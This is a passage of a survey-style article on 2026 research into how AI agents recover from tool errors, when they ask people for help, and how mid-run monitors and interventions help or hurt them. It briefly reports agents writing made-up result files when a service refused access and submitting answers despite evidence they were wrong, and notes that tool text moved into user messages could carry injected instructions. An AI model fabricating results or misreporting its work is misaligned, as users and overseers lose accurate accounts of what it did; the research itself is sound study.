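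In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and the program passed Fable's own check against a known solution. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the tester, shifted every point on the material's boundary by the same amount. The inside should have moved with the boundary, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed the independent evaluation.

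When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 75 when they switched roles. The first pairing had an estimated 88.8% chance of solving a task three times in a row, while the best single agent in the study reached 78.8%. But that agent used a different model, and the study did not test Astra or Fable alone with the ability to run code. Astra had solved 82.4% of the tasks in a single response, so it is unclear how much the tester contributed.

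The result also seems to conflict with the poor reviews in BOBA-Bench. The finite element tasks came with detailed mathematical specifications, and the tester could use the laws of physics to determine expected results without relying on the coder's interpretation. A change to a command-line library can't be checked against physical laws, and the behaviour to preserve may appear only in an earlier request that the reviewer has never seen. The tester could also send a program back many times, whereas each BOBA-Bench reviewer gave a single verdict. The testers still approved 16 programs that failed the independent evaluation.

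## What a tool's error message has to say

Coding agents repaired far more failures when the harness named the failed tests than when it reported only that the work had failed. An error message can also show where the action went wrong, what the software found there, and which actions it would have accepted. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which of these parts helps an agent recover.

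### One rejected command, four messages

The test used 50 small text adventures, each with three rooms and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran the plan from the start of the game. If the game rejected a command, the harness returned a message and the model wrote a new plan. The model could write up to four plans per game, including the first.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command (command 1, because the software counts from 0). The table shows each type of message for this failure, and how many of the 50 games each model solved with that type.

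| Type of message | Content in the spork game | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected value | label: action invalid; location: command 1; observed: open chest | 18 | 9 |
| All three parts, in prose | The rejected value was at command 1. The validator observed "open chest" and expected one of 12 commands, including "take spork from type 4 chest". | 35 | 29 |
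| All three parts, in named fields | label: action invalid; location: command 1; observed: open chest; expected: the same 12 commands | 36 | 29 |

An error message with all three parts in named JSON fields raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama compared with the raw error. Most of the gain came from the permitted commands. Adding them to the other two parts raised success by 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. The JSON fields had no clear advantage over prose, although both models needed slightly fewer calls with them.

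Extra attempts don't explain the gain, because every condition had the same limit. On a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the raw error solved no more games with eight calls than with four.

Qwen's first program passed the one visible test on all 15 short programming tasks, so the harness reported no errors, even though one of the programs was wrong.

### When a list gives away the answer

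The list of 12 commands in the spork game included the winning one. A plan had room for three more commands after "go east", so a program with no information about the goal could have tried up to nine of the 12 in three retries, though some choices, such as closing the chest, would have spoiled the rest of the plan. Ray and Goyal did not test random choices from the list, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the models choosing well.

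In this game, though, the model already seemed to have the goal of taking the spork, which was in its first plan. The list supplied the wording that the game accepts, but a manual could have supplied it before the first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues' objection to methods that search the web only when correcting therefore applies here too.

A list of valid options is fair help if the tool would return it in real use and can produce it without access to the solution. The game engine meets this standard because it lists whatever is possible in the current state, regardless of the quest. A booking system that lists valid airport codes also meets it. But if a field accepts only two values, rejecting one reveals the other. The harness showed at most the first 12 commands, in the game's own order, and Ray and Goyal did not test longer or reordered lists.

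### Steps the agent cannot take

A suggested action is useful only if the agent can carry it out. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 949 included a next step. Half of those steps were right only under conditions the server could not check, such as whether the reader had a terminal. For login and other credential errors, 62 of 67 steps required running a terminal command, changing a configuration or using a web page. A developer can do these things, but many agents can only call the tools they have.

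Xu and Wu then made one tool call fail in each of 168 scenarios and varied the error text. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which could only call the task's tools. The table shows the average percentage of trials in which the agents recovered.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and the tool to call | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
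| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

When the agent had made a malformed call, the text of the error message hardly mattered. The models in the text adventures did need a list of valid commands, because they otherwise had to guess the game's wording. These agents already had a list of tools to consult, and they were also much more capable models.

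The error message's text mattered much more when the fault was outside the call. After an expired login, agents that read only the cause usually called the login tool themselves. Adding a suggestion taken from a real server to run a command in a terminal cut recovery from 82% to 45%, although the login tool was still available. GPT-6 Astra's recovery fell from 75% to 6%, and it usually left the repair to the user. GPT-5.5's fell only from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models treat written instructions more literally, which fits how OpenAI and Anthropic describe their latest models. But they tested only OpenAI's models, and recovery fell much less for the small GPT-6 Luna than for Astra.

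The rate-limit results show that a more informative message can make recovery less likely. Agents often retried after reading "Operation failed.", but mostly gave up when told they had reached a limit. The message "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in only 6% of trials, compared with 88% when the message also named the call to repeat. Giving up was more reasonable than these scores suggest, because the agents had no clock and an immediate retry, which always worked in this test, could fail against a real limit.

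Agent developers usually can't rewrite the error messages of other companies' tools, but they can filter them. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every suggested step before the agent read the message, which brought the recovery rate for expired logins back up to 82%. The same filter would do harm when a permission is missing, because the agents never recovered from that error without a suggested step.

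### Recovery advice compared with a neutral reminder

A harness can also add its own advice. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested this on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agent had to read files, check the existing issues, create a new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the test mainly measured whether the agent could carry out the steps. Gupta injected faults such as short rate limits, server errors, a false confirmation and a permission withdrawn partway through.

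If the agent tried to finish with something missing, the harness could give it one more turn. In one condition, the message listed the unfinished steps, gave recovery advice, and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. In the other, a neutral reminder said it could continue and keep or revise its answer. The agent could tell from either message that the harness had not accepted its attempt to finish, so the comparison measures what the advice added beyond that.

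Compared with the reminder, advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. The direction of the last two changes is uncertain because some results are missing. GPT-4o mini succeeded only with the advice in two matched pairs and only with the reminder in 20. Those 20 all involved rate limits of one or five seconds. In each, the agent read the advice, made no further tool calls and reported that the rate limit had prevented it from finishing. The instruction to report blocked steps is a likely cause, but Gupta's follow-up tests could not isolate its effect.

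The harness may not need to send the model a message for short faults like these. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 48 rate-limited tasks without extra help, 46 when the harness automatically retried a failed call once, and 46 with a neutral reminder.

Gupta later revised the policy so that the harness also told the agent what the harness's records showed about earlier actions. For example, if GitLab creates an issue but the agent never receives the response, the agent might create a duplicate or give up. The revised message could include the new issue's number. On six new versions of the task, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with the revised policy and 142 with neutral feedback. Removing the issue numbers made no clear difference, but the messages still included other information from the records, so the experiment does not separate the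 effect of the information from that of the advice.

In the later tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without the revised policy, so they had almost no room to improve. Advice can still harm a strong model. In an earlier experiment, it lowered Sol's success by 7.9 points compared with the neutral reminder, and all 17 losses occurred during bursts of server errors.

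### The same words in a different place

Tsui found that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the position of feedback about failed tool calls has a similar effect.

In the first study, the harness added one sentence of advice to each error. For a temporary fault, the advice was that retrying the same call should work. The harness put it either in the tool's output or in a note at the end of the user's message. The table shows how often eight of the models then repeated the call, as a percentage of 60 conversations.

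| Model | Error without advice | Advice in the tool's output | Same advice in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 78 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 55 | 100 |

Besides the change in position, the note restated the call and its error, and the harness removed the original failed call from the conversation. Because the advice named the right action, the scores measure whether the models followed it, not whether they could diagnose the fault.

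Removing the failed call caused trouble when the model should have stopped. When the call was removed and a note was put in the user's earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling a tool after a permanent refusal in all 60 conversations, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original error, 2% when the failed call was removed, and 100% when the call was kept and a new message was added. Most other models did about equally well with either kind of note.

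Woo and colleagues then built the new-message version into the software that runs the model and tested it on whole tasks. They used ToolMaze, a set of tasks with planned tool failures that Zhu, Ma and colleagues presented in *When Tools Fail* (2026). On tasks with visible errors, the notes raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The notes made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

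Accurate information about the fault appears to matter more than where the advice is placed. The software had to infer the type of fault from the wording of the error, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. Another version always had the correct fault type and put its advice in the tool's output, which is usually the weaker position. Its success rate was 17 to 19 points higher still.

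The notes also seemed to prevent some invented results. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of made-up results in five, doing both in two runs. However, moving a tool's text into a user message may lead the model to give more authority to any malicious instructions in that text.

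### Finding another route

Sometimes an agent has to abandon a tool and find another way to do the task. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Agents had to search the library for functions they could use, and every question had at least two solutions using different functions. In the test condition, the harness blocked the agent's first solution but left another available. The agent received an explicit error message: "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

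Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when everything worked and 41.1% when its first route failed. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and the three open models also lost more than a third of their accuracy.

In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the agent's search results never included the function it needed. In another 12% to 26%, the function appeared but the agent never used it. These agents therefore did not necessarily misunderstand the error message. Qwen2.5-72B lost little accuracy after a failure when the prompt contained only the three functions relevant to the question, but its accuracy after a failure dropped below 40% when the prompt also contained dozens of irrelevant ones. As in the text adventures, the agent did much better when it had a short list of possible actions than when it knew only that its last action had failed.

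ToolMaze provides later evidence from stronger models. Its permanent errors include "Tool Permanently Removed" and "Access Forbidden", and none of the messages includes the name of a substitute. When another tool or short sequence could replace the failed one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 50% to 65% of these errors. When they had to switch to a different chain of several tools, they recovered from only 11% to 23%. Without faults, the same models completed 70% to 77% of all tasks. Newer models can therefore often make a simple substitution, but switching to a different chain remained difficult for models released in the first half of 2026. These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the tasks and scoring differ.

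Zhu and colleagues added a general warning to the prompt that tools might fail and that other combinations of tools might work. Recovery from permanent errors rose from 33.5% to 53.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 27.7% to 38.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this gain may have come from agents stopping when they should, because the prompt also told them to report when no route remained, and ToolMaze counts such a report as recovery in tasks with no alternative.

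Larger models do not seem much better at recovering from tool failures. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task completion but only 4.9 in recovery. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested models with 20 and 120 billion parameters on a mix of faults based on public bug reports. Average quality scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because most of the faults were permanent and there was no guarantee that a task could be completed another way.

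Agents that fail a task often keep using tools after an error without making progress. This happened in 48.6% of failed runs in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), while 26.7% ended too early. Agents in *PlanBench-XL* (2026) never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data, but some kept looking for tools to process output the failed call never produced.

This persistence varies between models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had a backup search tool when the main one kept failing. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed with the failing tool, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched. Wang and colleagues also removed every function that could solve the problem. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, but Qwen2.5 generally kept trying.

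## Agents that can ask a person for help

An agent can't fix some faults by finding another tool, because only a person knows the missing information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If that person never wrote the answers down, the agents can't look them up. They can guess, but code based on a wrong guess will probably run without an error.

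In experiments on such faults, researchers hide information from the agent and give it a way to ask for it. In most of these experiments, another language model answers in place of a person.

### How HiL-Bench hides information

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half require changing a software project, and half require turning a question into a database query. The developers started with tasks that strong models could already solve and put three to five gaps in each. In 42% of the gaps a needed fact is missing, in 36% the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% the requirements contradict each other. One database question is about "overcrowded" schools, but nothing the agent can read defines the word. Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work.

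The developers ran agents on the tasks without help, with all the missing answers supplied at the start, and with a tool for asking a person. They kept a task only if agents passed it less than 5% of the time without help and at least one model reached 85% with the answers supplied. This selection guarantees a large difference between no help and full information, so the difference isn't evidence of how often real tasks lack information. The selection doesn't determine how much of the difference an agent can close by asking.

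Llama-3.3-70B simulates the person, using a list of the gaps and their answers. If the agent asks directly about a gap, it gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the finished work. Let P be the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and R the share of the gaps it asks about. The score, called Ask-F1, is

2PR / (P + R)

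Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks five questions and hits two gaps scores 0.44. If it asks 50 questions and hits all four, it scores only 0.15, because its precision (P) is only 0.08. If it asks one question and it hits a gap, the agent scores 0.40.

### What agents failed to ask

The table gives results from the first half of 2026, in percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

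| Model | Tasks solved | Questions that hit a gap (P) | Gaps asked about (R) | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 40 | 49 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21 | 23 | 42 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15 | 62 | 29 | 40 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 56 | 18 | 28 |

Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75% to 91% of tasks when it was given all the person's answers. That is at least 70 percentage points more than it solved without them, whereas asking the person for help added about 20 points.

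The scores are this low partly because an agent has to close every gap in a task. If it has a 50% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four in one run out of 16, and it has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Even with a 90% chance per gap, it would ask about all four in only 66% of runs.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only one or two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than the average number of gaps (3.55), but covered only 35% of them. The simulated person rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague might answer, so the test may understate what such an agent could learn in practice.

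Agents also did not always ask for help when they noticed a problem. An LLM judge sorted the failed runs by cause and attributed 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failed database runs to pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In eight of these, the model submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it had a tool for asking a person.

Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' ranking of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the same ranking, well above its original 24, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. Still, the best score within the ranking has about doubled since Opus 4.6. The newer models have no published results with full information, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining loss comes from poor questions. Lack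 of coding skill is probably not the main cause, because Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* list scores of about 99% on a later version of the benchmark that supplied the software tasks.

Training can improve an agent's questions. HiL-Bench trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the task's information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps its questions covered. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks that it had not seen in training. Training only on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

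### Asking a client before starting work

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a client without limit, but only before it wrote the software. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and a second copy checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it.

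Li and colleagues also tested two of the models in two other conditions, one with no client and one with the complete requirements. The share of the lost performance that asking recovers is (A − N) / (F − N), where N, A and F are the success rates with no client, with asking and with full information.

| Model | No client | Asking | Full requirements | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
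| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 on HiL-Bench gives somewhere between a fifth and a third. The agents in SWE-Clar were newer and had an easier job. They were instructed to clarify important details before starting, so they didn't have to decide while working whether a question was worth asking. Their job was also easier because the client answered broad questions.

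Agents sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. In a separate run from the same conversation, Li and colleagues had the agents explain the requirements. Depending on the model, agents incorrectly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed. The agents' software met 86% to 91% of the requirements they explained correctly, compared with 34% to 68% of those they explained incorrectly.

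Asking everything at the start would also miss some of what real clients say. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

### Telling agents to ask

Coding agents often ask few questions unless their instructions push them to. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

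After Trinh and colleagues added a tool for asking questions and tuned the instructions, Codex reached 53% but Claude Code only 15%. Codex responded strongly to wording such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Claude Code tended to infer answers from the existing code instead of asking, and it improved when the instructions no longer allowed this.

That rule suits HiL-Bench because its developers made sure the code never contains the answer. In ordinary projects, the code often contains the answer, so an agent with the same instructions would keep asking its user about things it could have looked up.

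In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in which a research agent based on GPT-5-mini had to carry ten projects from idea to report. When the agent had a tool for asking questions and was encouraged to use it, it asked one question across all ten projects. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92.

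The average score was 0.39 without the tool, 0.36 when the agent was encouraged to use it and 0.24 when it had to ask questions. The last figure is poor evidence against human help, because no person answered the questions. Each one got an automatic message telling the agent to continue, which interrupted the agent without giving it any information.

### Corrections compared with questions

An agent that has to ask for help must notice the problem itself, whereas a user who corrects an agent has already noticed it and worked out what should change. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with agents that operate desktop software, such as video editors and 3D modelling programs. Kimi-K2.5 simulated the user, using scripted messages.

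The two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, completed 27.6% and 25.7% of the 152 interactive tasks. Both did best on the 17 tasks where the user gave concrete corrections and worst on the 32 where they had to ask for a missing detail. The Kimi agent was prompted to ask about ambiguous instructions, but agents mostly went with their first guess.

These groups contain different tasks, and 17 is a small number, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. A cleaner experiment would provide the same missing detail both as a correction and as the answer to a question.

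### What an answer costs

HiL-Bench penalizes irrelevant questions but ignores the time a person spends reading and answering relevant ones. The sales report and checkout example comes from a mathematical model by Wang and colleagues that does account for this time. In the model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The model applies a penalty for each notification, each answer and each period in which a task stays unfinished.

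An agent in the model can also search old records for the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain it and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three. At some point, asking a person becomes more worthwhile than searching again.

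An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can answer while the agent continues working. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything in the queue, so agents can't work out their priority separately. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how each pair of tasks delayed one another cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the system knows probabilities such as *p*, which a real agent would have to estimate.

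Agents can also save a person's attention by dropping questions whose answers don't matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a filter that has the agent write programs for different possible answers. If the programs behave the same way, the agent doesn't need to ask.

People supervise an agent less as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of real use of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Users who no longer check every step depend more on the agent to ask when it should. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. These figures don't show whether the questions were necessary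 or the answers helped.

### Wrong and vague answers

In the model by Wang and colleagues, every answer is correct. HiL-Bench returns exact, prepared answers, and SWE-Clar uses a second model to check the replies. These tests therefore show what agents can do with help from a reliable person, and leave out the effect of wrong answers.

A person's mistakes could matter a great deal, because a task with several gaps needs several correct answers. If a person is right 95% of the time, four independent answers are all right only 81% of the time. The agent also has little chance of catching a wrong answer. It asked because its files didn't contain the information, so it usually has nothing to check the reply against.

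Indirect evidence suggests that agents would act on a mistaken correction. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, coding agents that were falsely told their correct work had failed almost never resubmitted it unchanged. But the false report included no instructions about what to change, and a confident wrong instruction from a user could do more damage.

A vague answer may not help the agent. HiL-Bench requires every prepared answer to be specific, for example by naming the exact separator to put between two values. If a real user replied "use an appropriate separator", the agent would still have to guess, and might no longer detect that it was guessing.

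### Tests with real people

Experiments in which real people answer an agent's questions are much harder to find than experiments with simulated people. In the closest large study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks that normally use a simulated customer. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave complete information earlier and were less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them.

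*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. In both studies the participants followed a script about someone else's order, so they had less at stake than real customers and less knowledge of their own to contribute.

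Studies with real developers are small. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) had 14 people use a new programming assistant and Claude Code, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) analysed the responses of 16 people who watched agents replay their own past coding sessions.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines 162 messages that a person sent to a coding agent while it tried to speed up low-level numerical code. Only 19 were corrections. The large improvements followed questions in which the person directed the agent to a different part of the system or rejected its claim to have reached a limit. None followed a message that supplied information the agent lacked. The agent asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current result.

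This is a single project with no comparison run. The person's knowledge mattered more in a case that Emami and colleagues describe, in which a complexity theorist was using Gemini 3 Pro to write up a proof. The theorist pointed out earlier work that the draft had left out and corrected a false assumption in one of its lemmas. The model had not asked about either.

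## Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

An agent that asks for help chooses when to ask. A harness can also have a second model watch the run and message the agent when something looks wrong, whether or not the agent has noticed. This requires deciding whether to interrupt, at which step, and with what kind of help. Most experiments test interruptions only at the steps one monitor chose, but Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested them at nearly every step in *From Uncertainty to Action*.

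### Four kinds of help

Two mid-sized open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 932 tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Li and colleagues replayed each of these 1,864 runs up to every step except the last, inserting one message each time and letting the agent continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of message, which gave about 82,000 continuations, and compared each continuation's final score with the original run's. A run that had already succeeded has the full score, so a message can only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

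| Kind of help | Who writes the message | Outside information | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | the agent's own model | none | its view of what to do next, and an instruction to reflect before every later action |
| Critic | the agent's own model | what it reads in a copy of the environment | a critique and a corrected next action, or nothing if it finds no problem |
| Stronger model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the stronger model's knowledge | one action to carry out, with the reasoning behind it |
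| Past failures | the agent's own model | a note on common errors in other tasks | a diagnosis, up to three next actions, and the note |

Reflection is mid-run self-review. The critic checks its claims with tools, as in CRITIC. The guidance from past failures resembles Reflexion, except that its lessons come from other tasks. This guidance indirectly contains environment signals, because Li and colleagues compiled it from failed runs. All four writers saw only the steps so far and did not know how the original run had ended.

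### What each kind of help gained

Li and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each kind of help. At each step, the monitor used 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty to predict how much a message would change the score, and it intervened at most once per run. One version looked back over a finished run and rewound it to the most promising step, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. The other decided whether to intervene while the run was in progress. The table shows the gains for Gemma in percentage points.

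| Kind of help | AppWorld, rewound | AppWorld, live | ALFWorld, rewound | ALFWorld, live | WebShop, rewound | WebShop, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 4.5 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Reflection | 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Critic | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Monitor picks the kind | 3.5 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

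Some of these gains come from running part of the task again. A monitor that rewound Gemma's finished runs without adding a message gained 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. The critic and the stronger model gained only about a point more than that on ALFWorld, and reflection gained hardly any more on WebShop. Guidance from past failures gained 10.7 points on ALFWorld, but only 5.0 remained after subtracting the effect of rewinding at the same steps. For Qwen, 17.3 of 25.9 points remained on ALFWorld, but the subtraction eliminated its small live gain on AppWorld.

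Guidance from past failures had the highest average gain of the four kinds of help in every column, but it was not the best for every run. Different kinds rescued partly different runs, and the best step for giving help depended almost entirely on the kind. Within a failed run, the step rankings for any two kinds had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.19, where 1 would mean full agreement. This makes sense if agents lack different things. An agent that has forgotten a requirement can find it by rereading the task, but one that wrongly believes it has saved a file needs someone to check the file. The uncertainty measures gave little indication of what was missing, so only one of the six columns showed a better result when the monitor chose the kind of help than when it always gave guidance from past failures.

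The stronger model did not do best, probably because it had so little opportunity to help. It supplied one action and then Gemma continued alone, whereas the note on past failures stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. The stronger model also saw only the record of the run, without the note or direct access to the environment. A note from earlier failures can include a warning that an app returns long lists one page at a time, for example, which a capable model new to the app may not think to check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also may not be much better at these tasks than the agents it was helping, and in the MINT experiments, advice helped a lot only when it came from a far stronger model. The result therefore does not show that a stronger model would do worse if it had the same note or took over the rest of the task.

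Kamoi and colleagues' objection to help that arrives only at the correction stage also applies to the note, since the agent could have read it before starting. Reading it then might not work as well, though. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that lessons about failures can do harm when they are always in the prompt. One agent with three such lessons found a suitable product on WebShop but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Removing the lessons about failures from a larger set of advice raised the average WebShop score from 0.335 to 0.391. Their system, Sentry, shows the agent a lesson only after detecting a matching failure.

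### Harm to runs that were going well

On AppWorld runs that had succeeded, a message at a random step lowered the average score with all four kinds of help. With the most harmful kind, the loss was 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. A task scores either one or zero, so about 14 and 32 of every hundred successful runs turned into failures. (Rerunning the later steps can change a result by itself, so the messages may not be responsible for every loss.)

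Qwen succeeded on 65.5% of AppWorld tasks without help. A harness that sent a message this harmful in every run would lose 0.655 × 0.32, or about 21 percentage points, and would have to rescue 61% of the failed runs to break even. When Li and colleagues intervened once in every run, at a step chosen from training data, Qwen's success rate fell by 9.9 points on AppWorld but rose from 52.5% to 69.0% on ALFWorld. Their monitor avoided much of the harm by limiting the share of successful runs it interrupted, with a target limit between 5% and 30% depending on the setting.

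A monitor can predict failure well and still make the agent perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it would rate the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the run would probably fail, without a diagnosis. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower, while GLM-4.7's changed by less than four points.

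Nearly all of the harm on HotpotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. After one of its actions was undone, an agent would often abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off further interruptions. Adding a short explanation of what might be wrong, written by the agent's own model, did not reliably help. Qwen-3-8B did better than with the plain warning, but MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

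The break-even condition for self-review also applies to interruptions. In Vasudev and colleagues' notation, interrupting rescues a share *r* of failing runs and disrupts a share *d* of successful runs, so it helps only if the agent's failure rate is above *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for interruptions to help. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, so they were expected to help. On the full set of 202 tasks, interrupting it with a warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

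Better prediction would not have helped much. If the harness had interrupted only the HotpotQA runs that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points. Both figures are upper limits because they assume perfect knowledge. A monitor may also score well at prediction just by detecting difficult tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing such actions using the same number of attempts for each.

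### Errors that agents resolve without advice

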